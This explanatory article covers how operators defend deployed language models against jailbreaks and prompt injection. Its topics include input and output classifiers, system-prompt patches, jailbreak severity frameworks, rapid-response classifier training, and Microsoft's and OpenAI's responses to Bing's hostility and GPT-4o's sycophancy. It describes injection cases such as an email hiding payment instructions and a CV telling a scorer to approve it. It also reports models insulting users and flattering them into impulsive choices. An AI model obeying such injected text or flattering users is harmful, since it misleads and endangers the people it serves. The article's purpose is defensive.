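# Patching in front of an AI model or retraining it: how exploited weaknesses are fixed, and what each fix costs

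## What a patch in front of a model is, and how it differs from retraining

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots and coding assistants, consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which together predict what comes next in a text. Training sets the weights, and they normally stay fixed while the model is in service. Ordinary software around the model, run by its operator, collects each request, passes it to the model and returns the answer. People regularly find ways to make these systems misbehave. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model does something its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email or a web page, to divert it from what its user asked for.

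The operator can respond with a patch, which adds a rule, an instruction or a filter to the surrounding software and leaves the model's weights unchanged. It can instead retrain the model, changing the weights through further training, whether the result is a small adjustment or a whole new version. The usual contrast, that a patch takes days and retraining takes many months, is only roughly right, partly because some patches involve training of their own.

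### One request through a deployed system

Suppose an office worker asks an AI assistant to read the morning's email and pay any invoices due. One of the emails contains hidden instructions to send money to a stranger's account.

The request first goes through an input check. The simplest kind is a list of forbidden words or patterns, which the operator patches by adding a line. A classifier, a smaller model that labels text as allowed or blocked, can assess the meaning of a whole passage. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Claude Fable 5, one of its most capable public models. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, these classifiers also check files, search results and the assistant's memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger a block. The invoice case needs this wider check because the worker's own request is harmless.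 By default, Anthropic's apps rerun a blocked request instead of refusing it outright. They use a less capable model, currently Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for offensive cybersecurity. The operator can change which requests go to this fallback without changing either model.

How quickly an operator can change a classifier depends on how the classifier works. Fable 5's biology classifier was trained on labelled examples. To make it block fewer harmless questions, Anthropic rewrote the rules behind it, produced new training data from them and retrained it, which took "several weeks" according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). This still counts as a patch because Anthropic retrained only the classifier, not the main model. Other classifiers read a written policy each time they label something. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an internal tool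 of this type, whose policies OpenAI can update faster than it could retrain a classifier. However, OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still be more accurate, and that reasoning from a policy can take a lot of time and computing power.

Many hosted filters return only a yes or a no, without a score whose threshold the operator could adjust, so sometimes the operator can change only the wording of the prompt. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) addresses this situation, using a general-purpose model as a filter by instructing it to answer BLOCK or ALLOW. The method searches for the instructions that let through the largest share of harmless requests while keeping the share of missed attacks at or below a limit the operator sets. Every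 filter involves this trade-off between allowing harmless requests and catching attacks.

Next the software assembles the model's input. Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023) describes how the company's AI search service sends the model the user's prompt, the recent conversation, the top search results and a "metaprompt" together. The metaprompt, which most of the industry calls a system prompt, contains the operator's standing instructions. Adding a sentence to it is probably the cheapest patch. For the invoice assistant, that sentence might tell the model never to follow payment instructions found inside an email.

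Adding a rule to the prompt does not guarantee that the model will follow it. In *Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025), the baseline for reducing toxic language was a fixed instruction to "Generate safe responses", which brought only marginal gains. A similar instruction did little against gender bias. The test models were small open ones from 2023 and 2024, and the instructions were very vague, so these results are weak evidence of how a current model would respond to a specific instruction.

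Arif and colleagues' own proposal is a borderline case. They put a learned prefix in front of the input, made of 50 "virtual tokens", which are strings of numbers that take the place of words but don't correspond to any text. Training adjusts the prefix and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the method counts as a patch. For the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, the prefix adds 0.003% to the parameter count. The first round of training teaches the model, through the prefix, to imitate the answers of a safer reference model, and the second teaches it to prefer those answers to the ones the unpatched model gave. Arif and colleagues report safety gains on toxicity, bias and refusal of harmful requests comparable to those of stronger safety-trained models. But the method needs a safer model to imitate, so someone must already have done the slow work of making one.

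Operators can also watch the model while it runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company added "activation classifiers" to the safeguards around GPT-5.6. Such classifiers use the numbers that a model computes internally while producing an answer.

An output check can inspect the model's answer before the user sees it, using much the same tools as an input check. When Bing's classifiers flagged something, Microsoft's system could withhold the answer, steer the user to another topic or send them to ordinary search results. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such filters, counts a jailbreak as successful only if the filter returns "allow" and the model still produces harmful content, so an attacker has to beat both. The two failure rates can't simply be multiplied, though, because an attacker can design a request with both layers in mind.

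The last checkpoint matters only for systems that take actions. If the assistant can make payments, the payment software can require a person's approval, cap the amount or accept only known accounts. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) groups these with other fixed controls, such as read-only defaults and lists of permitted network addresses, and notes that they do not depend on the model reasoning perfectly under attack. In the invoice case, a list of approved payees stops the transfer even if the hidden text has passed every earlier check and fooled the model. The list would not stop the model from writing a misleading summary of the same email. OpenAI uses classifiers at this stage to monitor GPT-6 Astra, its newest flagship. They check the model's reasoning and actions and halt anything that looks unauthorised. A ChatGPT user may then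 have to review the action before the task continues, while a task running through the programming interface stops.

Usage limits are separate from this sequence. An operator can cap the number of requests or the length of a conversation, or restrict what some accounts may do, without inspecting any text.

### Changing the weights

The smallest change to the model itself is fine-tuning, which means training it further on chosen examples, such as requests it should have refused paired with good refusals. Adversarial training uses attacks as the examples, so that the model learns to resist them. A new model version may include both, along with many other changes. Arif and colleagues say that vendors typically release major versions once or twice a year, but they cite no source for this figure.

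On OpenAI's own set of cybersecurity jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, against 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI credits new training techniques for the improvement, but the two are different models, and the comparison cannot separate the effect of safety training from everything else that changed. OpenAI has also kept its filters, and still combines trained refusals with classifiers and offline detection of misuse.

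Those percentages also help to explain why nobody can repair a model the way a programmer repairs a program. In ordinary software, a programmer can usually find the line that fails to check an input and correct it, and the program then rejects that input every time. A language model has no such line, because its tendency to refuse requests for malware comes from a great many weights acting together, and those weights also help it write code or explain a news story. The flaw shows up as a rate, so GPT-5.6 Sol refused some of the jailbreak attempts and let others through. Training can raise the refusal rate, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse the next wording, and it may also change behaviour that nobody meant to change.

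Many operators cannot retrain the model themselves because they rent it over the internet and usually do not have its weights. They can change their own prompts, filters and tool permissions, but must wait for the vendor to make any other change.

### Virtual patching, the precedent in web security

In web security, this sort of stopgap has long been called a "virtual patch". It is a layer in front of a web application that intercepts attempts to exploit a known flaw before they reach it. The application's source code doesn't change, so the flaw remains. Vendors of intrusion-prevention systems, which screen network traffic for attacks, coined the term "virtual patching", according to *Virtual Patching Best Practices* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security.

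OWASP's *Virtual Patching Cheat Sheet* uses the real example of a shopping-cart plugin for WordPress websites. The plugin passed one field of a web address, `reqID`, to its database without checking it, so an attacker could put database commands there. This attack is called SQL injection, after the language programs use to query databases. The cheat sheet offers two patches. The first is a block list that rejects any request with a single quotation mark in the field, because the published attack contained one. The second is an allow list that rejects anything other than digits, because the field should only ever hold a whole number. Block lists are quicker to write but easier to evade. OWASP warns especially against a patch that blocks only the exact attack reported.

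OWASP considers correcting the source code a better repair in principle than adding a filter, but developers may be busy, or the code may belong to someone else. A filter can reduce the risk sooner, and OWASP's cheat sheet gives this as the reason to use one: "50% reduction in 10 minutes is better than 100% reduction in 48 hrs". Different teams can work on the filter and the code at the same time.

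Much of this carries over to AI models, including the position of the firm that depends on someone else's code. The allow list carries over worst, because itTherefore requires an exact description of valid input, which exists in the WordPress case but not for chat messages. An operator can still list the payees a payment assistant may use, but can hardly list what people may say to it. OWASP considers that virtual patches need less testing than ordinary ones because they don't change the source code. This reasoning applies less well to system prompts. Adding a sentence to one doesn't change the model's weights, but the sentence becomes part of the input to every request, so it can change answers that have nothing to do with the attack.

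### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

OWASP describes virtual patching as ideally suited to injection-type flaws, but on 8 December 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against inferring that it also suits prompt injection. In the warning, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, acknowledges that the two attacks are similar because in both, something supplied as data ends up working as an instruction. He gives the example of a job candidate who hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring system to approve it.

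SQL injection can be fixed at its root because a database engine treats commands and stored values as different things. Programmers can enforce that separation with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the engine never interprets the input as a command. A language model has no equivalent separation to enforce. It receives instructions and data as one run of text and only predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model to prioritise its operator's instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes an attack harder but does not create a real boundary. David C therefore thinks it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be.

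He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges can trick into acting for them. He argues that classical confused deputies can be fixed but models are "inherently confusable", so designers should limit what a confused model can do. In practice that favours fixed limits on actions over filters on content. He is wary of deny-lists of known bad phrases because an attacker can keep rewording. He likes the simplicity of a rule that drops a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. Under that rule, an assistant reading mail from strangers could not make payments.

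This argument applies to prompt injection and only partly to jailbreaks. A user who attempts a jailbreak is entitled to give the model instructions, so even separating instructions from data perfectly would not block the attempt. Stopping it requires judging whether the request is acceptable, and permission lists help little when the harm is in the text of the answer.

### Bing's chat limits in 2023

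One of the first widely noticed patches on a chatbot applied to good and bad requests alike. Microsoft opened a preview of its AI-enhanced Bing in February 2023, and users soon posted conversations in which it was rude or hostile. TweakTown's *Microsoft slaps limitations on Bing Chat after AI produces concerning answers* recounts that Bing declared one user an "enemy" after the user kept pressing it with questions. Microsoft blamed long sessions. Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior* quotes the company as saying that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or users could provoke it into answers outside its intended tone.

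On 17 February Microsoft capped chats at 5 turns per session and 50 per day, a turn being one question and one reply. In *The new Bing & Edge*, the post announcing the cap, it argued that few people would notice, because the "vast majority" found their answers within 5 turns and only about 1% of conversations ran to 50 or more messages. The 1% figure doesn't show how many people the session cap would affect, since a 5-turn cap also cuts off conversations of 6 or 20 turns. Many users objected, and Microsoft began raising the limits within a week or so (Windows Central, *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*). Further increases followed in March (Huculak, 2023, *Microsoft ups Bing AI chats per session and day limits*) and another in June (Neowin, *Microsoft Bing Chat expands to 300 daily turns and 30 in-session turns*).

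| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| About a week later | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 14 March | 15 | 150 |
| 27 March | 20 | 200 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Microsoft could enforce the cap with a simple counter, without a classifier or a theory of what had gone wrong inside the model. The cap ended long conversations whether they were harmless or hostile. By late March, Microsoft had raised the session limit back above 15 questions, the length at which it had found the problem. It was changing the service daily in those months, so outsiders cannot tell from the higher limits alone whether the model had improved or the company had become more willing to accept occasional strange answers.

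## Judging a reported weakness and choosing the first response

Microsoft's cap on Bing chats affected every user. An operator with a specific report can respond more selectively, but it must first find out whether the weakness is real, what an attacker gains from it and how quickly it could spread. It can then add a patch, restrict access, go back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved version of the model's weights), or leave the problem for the next round of training.

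### Checking the report

The operator should first try to reproduce the result many times on the same model version, with the same system prompt and tools. Language models can answer the same request differently each time, and Kumari's *Explained* cites Microsoft's observation that a prompt that fails once may succeed when repeated or modified. A technique that works once in 200 tries is a much smaller problem than one that works nine times in ten. A subject expert also has to check the answers, because a model can produce convincing attack code that doesn't run.

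Reproducing the attack also shows how far it got. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only those requests through. A narrow harmful jailbreak gets one specific kind of dangerous help, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of it.

The operator next checks what attackers can already do without the model by giving the same task to weaker public models and to ordinary tools such as vulnerability scanners. If these do just as well, blocking the request on the stronger model will hardly slow an attacker down. When Amazon researchers reported a bypass of Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic found that every other model it tried could reproduce the one exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) demonstrated in the report.

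For a fair comparison, the weak model should start with only the information the attacker had, because finding a flaw in a file already known to contain one is much easier than searching a large program. The operator also benefits if the test shows that its model gave the attacker no special help, which is a good reason to let outsiders repeat the test.

It is risky to assume that only the person reporting a weakness knows about it. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that one of its authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of four leading models by combining simple public techniques. Anyone else could have tried the same combinations.

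### Four criteria for severity

In June 2026 the industry had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic proposed four criteria, which it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Capability gain and breadth describe what the attacker gets, while ease of weaponization and discoverability describe how soon the jailbreak could cause harm outside the laboratory.

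Two invented cases show how the criteria work. In the mild case, a researcher privately reports that it took dozens of carefully worded attempts to get a coding assistant to explain a flaw in one outdated program, and that the explanation was a little clearer than what public tools provide. In the severe case, someone posts a short prompt on a public forum that gets a model to write working attacks on many kinds of software, including attacks that no public tool can produce.

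| Criterion | What it measures | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Low: a slightly clearer explanation | Highest: expert-level attacks unavailable elsewhere |
| Breadth | How many distinct attack tasks the same technique works on | Zero: one flaw in one program | High: many kinds of flaw and target |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Low: skilled prompting and many retries | High: works on the first try |
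| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Zero: a trusted researcher has kept it private | Highest: already online |

A fuller draft from Anthropic, which applies only to cybersecurity, turns the scores into a Cyber Jailbreak Severity level. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Mitchell (2026) reported on 3 July, in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, that the company adds the four scores together and treats the highest totals as critical. The severe case would be critical, and the mild one would be near the bottom. If the comparison with weaker models showed no capability gain, scoring would stop there and the mild case would be CJS-0.

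The same behaviour can score differently over time because capability gain depends on what other tools can do. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A jailbroken model that found it in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have given attackers something valuable, but finding it today gives them nothing because every scanner detects it. A score can also rise, as it would if somebody published the private technique in the mild case, which scores zero for discoverability until then. An operator that decides to wait therefore needs to keep the report open.

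Simple addition can give a middling total to a jailbreak with a very dangerous result if the jailbreak is narrow, difficult and secret. The draft therefore treats the total as a minimum, so reviewers may raise the level but can't lower it. They might raise it because one output is dangerous enough by itself, because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unsolved problem, or because no fix will be available soon. The last reason makes severity depend partly on how quickly the operator can respond. Letting reviewers raise the level also means that much of the rating of the worst cases depends on their judgement, which the scoring was supposed to make more consistent.

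The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, released version 1.0 of its own framework in November 2026. It keeps the four ideas under slightly different names: capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The framework scores each from 0 to 3, and the capability gain score sets both a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*). The ceiling should stop a useless jailbreak from getting a high rating just because it is famous and easy to use. According to Kumari, the Forum is still testing the framework against different jailbreaks and is taking comments until 21 December, so an operator would be unwise to tie automatic decisions to its scores yet.

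0DIN, which runs a bug bounty programme (paying outsiders to report flaws), measures something different. Its *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives 25% of the weight to the share of vendors affected, 15% to the share of models affected, 30% to how many harmful subjects the technique works on and 30% to the quality of the answers. In the worked example, a technique that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and produces answers of 80% quality scores 6.95 out of 10. 0DIN uses the system to sort hundreds of submissions a month. It suits a firm that has to compare reports about many companies' models, but the formula has no term for what an attacker could already get elsewhere. A technique that extracted textbook chemistry from every model on the market could therefore score very well.

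None of these scores measures how much damage a jailbreak would do inside a particular business's systems. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone. A trick that makes a chatbot rude is a nuisance, but if the same trick works on the invoice assistant from the previous section, the assistant could send money to a stranger. The operator should treat that as serious even if the model has revealed no dangerous knowledge.

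### When a fast response is enough

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, argue that since nobody has built a model that withstands every jailbreak, developers should also get good at spotting new ones and quickly blocking whole families of them. They specify when this would work.

The operator has to find the weakness early. Bug bounties and monitoring help, especially if most of the people who discover jailbreaks are well-meaning and use much the same methods as criminals. Peng and colleagues also assume in their tests that the operator can recognise a harmful answer after the model has sent it, which requires keeping records of the model's answers.

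The operator must also be able to release a fix quickly, so it needs testing and deployment procedures in place beforehand. The fix has to cover variations on the attack as well as the examples already seen. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how a rapid-response system works may design new attacks to evade it.

Finally, each failure must do fairly little harm, so that the operator can act before serious damage builds up. This is more likely if an attacker needs a long series of exchanges to achieve anything. It also helps if people try a new jailbreak on something trivial, such as making the model repeat a swear word, before using it for something dangerous, because the trivial attempts serve as a warning.

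An invented example shows how a patch's speed and quality each affect the number of misuses. Suppose attackers successfully misuse a model 200 times a day, and retraining will remove the weakness after 60 days. Without a patch, there will be 12,000 misuses. If the operator releases a patch that stops 95% of them at the end of day 3, there will be 600 misuses before the patch and 570 over the remaining 57 days, for a total of 1,170.

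If attackers adapt and the patch stops only half of the misuses from day 18, the first 3 days still add 600 misuses and the next 14 add 140, but the last 43 add 4,300. The total is 5,040, more than four times what it would be if the patch had held. An operator that measured the patch only in its first two weeks would miss this increase.

| Response | Misuses in 60 days |
|---|---|
| No patch | 12,000 |
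| 95% patch after day 3 | 1,170 |
| The same patch, but only 50% effective from day 18 | 5,040 |
| 95% patch after day 10 | 2,500 |
| 50% patch after day 1, then 95% patch after day 10 | 1,600 |

The last two rows support using a rough patch while preparing a better one. OWASP gives the same justification for virtual patches. In this example the rough patch prevents 900 misuses, and the operator would have to weigh that against the harmless requests it blocks during those nine days. The calculation starts on the first day of misuse, which may be well before the first report. Every extra day before the 95% patch adds 190 misuses, whether the operator spends it writing the patch or doesn't know about the problem.

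### Why one catastrophic answer changes the decision

All these totals treat every misuse as about equally bad. That is reasonable for spam or crude insults, but not when a single answer could help someone cause a disaster. A patch can stop the model from giving the answer again, but anyone who already has it can still use it. Peng and colleagues accept that rapid response alone may be inadequate in such cases.

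If each misuse in the example independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster over the 60 days would be about 70% without a patch. The 95% patch after day 3 would reduce it to about 11%, a large improvement but still an intolerable risk. Even a perfect patch at the same time would leave about 6%, all from the first 3 days.

For dangers of this kind, most of the protection has to be in place before anyone finds the weakness. Developers can, for example, set a wide safety margin or release the model only to trusted customers. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms that a jailbreak belongs to the most severe class. Its example of that class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banking systems, so a rapid patch would help but would come after the disaster had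 begun.

### Choosing between the four responses

A patch is the natural first response when the operator can describe what it wants to block and the harm builds up gradually. For the invoice assistant, the patch could be a limit on payments, which may be quicker to add than a text filter.

Restricting access makes more sense when the possible harm is severe and no reliable patch is ready. The operator might suspend particular accounts, switch off a tool or limit a capability to verified customers, but it can only restrict access selectively if it knows who its customers are. In June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the order came after the company did not immediately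 fix the reported jailbreak and disable access. If an operator delays, someone else may decide what restrictions to impose.

Going back to an earlier checkpoint works if a recent update introduced the fault. It doesn't fix a jailbreak that also worked on the old version, and it loses the update's other improvements. A firm that rents its model can do this only while the vendor keeps the old version available.

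Waiting for retraining is defensible in a mild case like the one above, where a patch could easily inconvenience more people than the weakness would harm. If a weakness is severe and no patch can stop it, waiting is much harder to defend, and the operator should restrict access until the model is retrained.

### OpenAI's reversal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI used two of these responses within about a day of each other to address sycophancy in GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update had led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts and encourage impulsive decisions, without any jailbreak. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much emphasis on short-term feedback from users. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

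The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gives the timeline. OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, it could see the problem clearly from user feedback and its own monitoring, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

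The system prompt may have contributed to the problem as well as to the fix. Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, found that the earlier prompt told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. He also quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI employee, as saying that the original system message had "unintended behavior effects" and that the company had found an antidote. OpenAI later blamed mainly the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the reward signal that had kept sycophancy in check. If so, rewording the prompt could only have been a partial fix. OpenAI said that the new prompt reduced much of the harm but published no measurements, and it restored the old model too soon afterwards for outsiders to judge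 the prompt by itself.

Before the release, some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because its standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. None of its required pre-release tests measured sycophancy specifically.

OpenAI could replace the faulty weights in about a day because it already had a set that behaved better and didn't have to train a new one. The replacement also removed the rest of the update, including attempts to improve the model's use of memory and give it fresher data.

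## Building and releasing a patch within days

OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but if a jailbreak works on every saved version of a model, the operator has to build a new fix. A rule that blocks one phrase may take minutes to write. Training a classifier takes longer, and much of the work is preparing the training examples.

### Preparing the examples

The operator first gathers examples of the attack, such as the original report, similar requests from its logs and its own testers' attempts. One example can be enough to start, but several make it easier to distinguish the technique from one person's wording. Sangfor Technologies, a Shenzhen company that sells a safety filter for language models, collects at least 30 examples, according to *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Its staff also describe what should and should not count. For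 gambling, coaching someone to bet or cheat counts, but discussing gambling in order to regulate or discourage it does not.

The operator needs to keep some examples out of training for the final test. Uber does this for the filters on its customer-facing assistants. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) explains that the company keeps each group of near-duplicates, or of variants from the same attack campaign, entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set. Otherwise a patch could pass the test by recognising text almost identical to its training examples.

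A language model can then write variants that use the same technique for other harmful purposes. For the invoice assistant, these might include hidden instructions to change a supplier's bank details or forward the payroll. A person or another model has to check the variants, because Peng and colleagues found that many no longer contained the harmful request. If these keep the label "harmful", the classifier learns to block innocent text.

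The training set also needs harmless examples that resemble attacks. If every example that mentions new bank details is an attack, the classifier will probably block a message from a supplier who really has changed banks. A written policy helps developers decide which examples to label as harmful. Anthropic's policy for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers has four categories: prohibited uses, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign uses. Writing ransomware is prohibited, while taking apart existing malware to see how it works is benign, although the two requests could share most of their vocabulary.

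The harmless look-alikes an operator needs depend on what is new about the attack. When attackers disguise familiar requests in a new way, Sangfor mostly uses ordinary harmless text in the same disguise, so that the classifier doesn't learn to flag the disguise itself. When the subject is new, every harmless example deals with that subject, because unrelated text would let the classifier do well just by detecting the subject.

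### Choosing a rule and setting its threshold

A pattern rule, such as the block list in the WordPress example, is usually the quickest patch to write. This kind of list is easy to evade, but Wang and colleagues note that pattern rules take little compute to run and that people can see why a rule blocked something.

Uber uses rules in plain language instead. A 30-billion-parameter model filters requests using lists of what each assistant should accept or reject, and staff change the filter by editing the lists. An allow list is practical here because each assistant has a narrow job. On a benchmark that Pal and colleagues built, adding a block list to the allow list raised the share of attacks caught from 97.0% to 99.2%, but it also raised the share of legitimate messages blocked from 3.6% to 8.2%.

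A trained classifier usually gives each request a score, and the operator chooses the score above which it blocks. Suppose an operator tries three thresholds on 1,000 unseen attacks and 100,000 ordinary requests, with these invented results:

| Block if the score is above | Attacks caught | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 970 | 1,000 |
| 0.80 | 930 | 200 |
| 0.95 | 820 | 30 |

If the old filter blocked 200 of the same harmless requests, a threshold of 0.80 would keep that number unchanged. Peng and colleagues set their threshold this way, which makes the comparison fair because a classifier can always catch more attacks by blocking more of everything. But they set it using the training data. An operator should use fresh data, since classifiers tend to be more accurate on examples they were trained on. Where a missed attack would be very dangerous, the operator may choose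 to accept the first row, as Anthropic does with its safety margin.

### Testing the patch and releasing it in stages

Uber tests each proposed change on three sets of examples. One contains clear cases that the filter must still get right, another contains attacks and difficult borderline requests, and the third comes from live traffic. A change must meet the required standard on all three, so better results on attacks cannot make up for new mistakes on ordinary requests.

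The set of harmless test requests needs to be large because the errors that matter may be rare. If a patch blocks none of 300 representative harmless requests, the operator can be about 95% confident that it wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of them in general. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 requests without a mistake. On a service that handles a million harmless requests a day, a 0.1% error rate would still block 1,000 of them.

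After a person approves the change, Uber runs it in "shadow mode", where the new filter labels a sample of live traffic but only the old filter's decisions take effect. Disagreements between the two show where to look for problems but not which filter is right, so a stronger model judges the request without seeing the filter's decision. Uber also has the disputed cases and a sample of the agreed ones checked independently before counting errors. It then lets the new filter block requests in a limited part of the traffic, and finally in all of it.

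Shadow mode leaves the weakness open, so an operator in a hurry could deploy a narrow rule immediately while testing the broader classifier in shadow mode.

Uber saves each approved version of its lists as a separate snapshot and distributes it as a settings change, without redeploying the software that runs the model. If a new version causes problems, staff can stop the rollout and restore the previous snapshot. Restoring an old filter also lets the original attack through again, a drawback that OpenAI's GPT-4o reversal did not have. It therefore makes sense to decide before release how many wrongly blocked requests would justify going back, and what temporary limit would replace the patch.

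Pal and colleagues report that in production Uber's filters block fewer than 1% of legitimate messages and let through fewer than 2% of the messages they should stop. These are the company's own figures. The filters check users' messages and the assistant's final answers but not the steps in between, so a harmful action could happen before the output check.

### An early test with one example of each attack

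Peng and colleagues tested in 2024 how well an operator could defend a model after seeing very few attacks. They protected three models (GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Mistral-7B) with the same input classifier, Llama-Guard-2-8B, and attacked them with six known jailbreak strategies. In the hardest condition, the operator saw one successful example of each strategy. A language model then made 1,000 attempts per strategy to write similar attacks with different harmful goals, and the operator used these variants to build five kinds of patch.

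| Patch | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules | A language model writes a character pattern for each known attack | Strong on the same kind of attack, much weaker on altered ones |
| Fine-tuned classifier | Further training on attacks and harmless requests | Best on both |
| Simple statistical classifier | Converts each request into numbers and compares them with those of known attacks and harmless requests | Also lost much of its effect on altered attacks |
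| Classifier with examples | The existing classifier sees the five most similar known attacks alongside each request | Held up better on altered attacks |
| Added reminder | A language model writes a sentence to append to the user's request | Sometimes better on altered attacks than on the originals |

The test attacks pursued harmful goals that the defender had not seen. One set used the observed strategies unchanged, and the other altered them, for example by using a different disguise. Fine-tuning the classifier reduced the attack success rate by an average of 99.6% on the first set and 93.6% on the second. For every 1,000 attacks that would have succeeded without the patch, about 4 would still succeed in the first set and 64 in the second.

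With one example per strategy, the pattern rules also cut the success of unaltered attacks more than 15-fold, but they lost far more of their effect than the fine-tuned classifier did when the attacks changed. The way Peng and colleagues built the rules probably explains this. The language model wrote a pattern for one attack at a time and tried again, up to five times, if the pattern missed that attack or matched a known harmless request. A pattern that matched a distinctive phrase would pass both checks, but an attacker could remove the phrase without changing anything important. The classifier learned from roughly 5,000 to 6,000 attacks and as many harmless requests, so no single phrase would have been enough to separate them.

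When Peng and colleagues trained the classifier only on repeated copies of the observed examples, 12% of attacks across both test sets succeeded, compared with about 1.3% when they used the full set of variants. Switching from the weakest to the strongest language model for writing the variants helped less. It cut the remaining success rate by about 40%, and some models in between did not fit the trend.

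Every method made the system refuse more harmless requests. Peng and colleagues call the increases acceptable, and the fine-tuned classifier's increase minimal. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, because the harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of messages to ChatGPT, from which they had filtered inappropriate content. A test like this contains few of the borderline questions that a new patch is most likely to block. The fine-tuned classifier had also trained on other WildChat requests, which Peng and colleagues acknowledge probably explains part of its good result.

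The experiment measured how many examples a defender needs, not how many hours the work takes. Peng and colleagues also prepared the altered attacks in advance and did not adapt them to each patch.

### A classifier that Sangfor updates in 16 to 24 hours

Ming and colleagues report timings for a classifier sold by Sangfor, which has updated it since April 2026 using a system called SESG (Self-Evolving Safety Guardrails). Two of the eight authors work for Sangfor and the lead author was an intern there, so the company has an interest in the results. The classifier has 1.7 billion parameters, small enough to retrain completely for each new threat.

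| Stage | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the weakness and describe it | 2 hours |
| Language models write about 4,000 examples | 5 hours |
| Software checks the examples and selects a training set | 3 hours |
| Training on eight Nvidia H100 chips | 6 hours |
| **Total** | **16 hours** |
| Corrective training, if needed | 8 more hours |

Sangfor's staff previously took 40 to 90 hours per threat, labelling examples by hand and usually retraining several times. A round with SESG takes 16 hours and requires only about two hours of human work. Ming and colleagues say SESG needs roughly a fifth of the time, which is accurate for the slowest manual cases, but the saving over a 40-hour job is 60%.

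Three different language models write the examples, half harmful and half harmless, and the current classifier labels each one eight times. SESG keeps every example that the classifier ever gets wrong or is unsure about. It also keeps some easy ones, allowing more of these on whichever side (harmful or harmless) the classifier handles better. In the gambling round, a classifier trained only on the difficult examples blocked 8.8% of the harmless test requests, compared with 1.5% for one trained on the mix of difficult and easy ones. Training on all 4,000 examples worked almost as well as training on the 2,740 in the mix, so the main benefit of the selection is a smaller training set.

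SESG trains each new version of the classifier from the same base model, Qwen3-1.7B, rather than continuing to train the one in service. It uses the new examples and all the data it has kept from earlier rounds, so old threats stay in the training data. If a round goes wrong, Sangfor can discard the result without carrying its faults into the next version. The drawback is that the training set grows with every threat.

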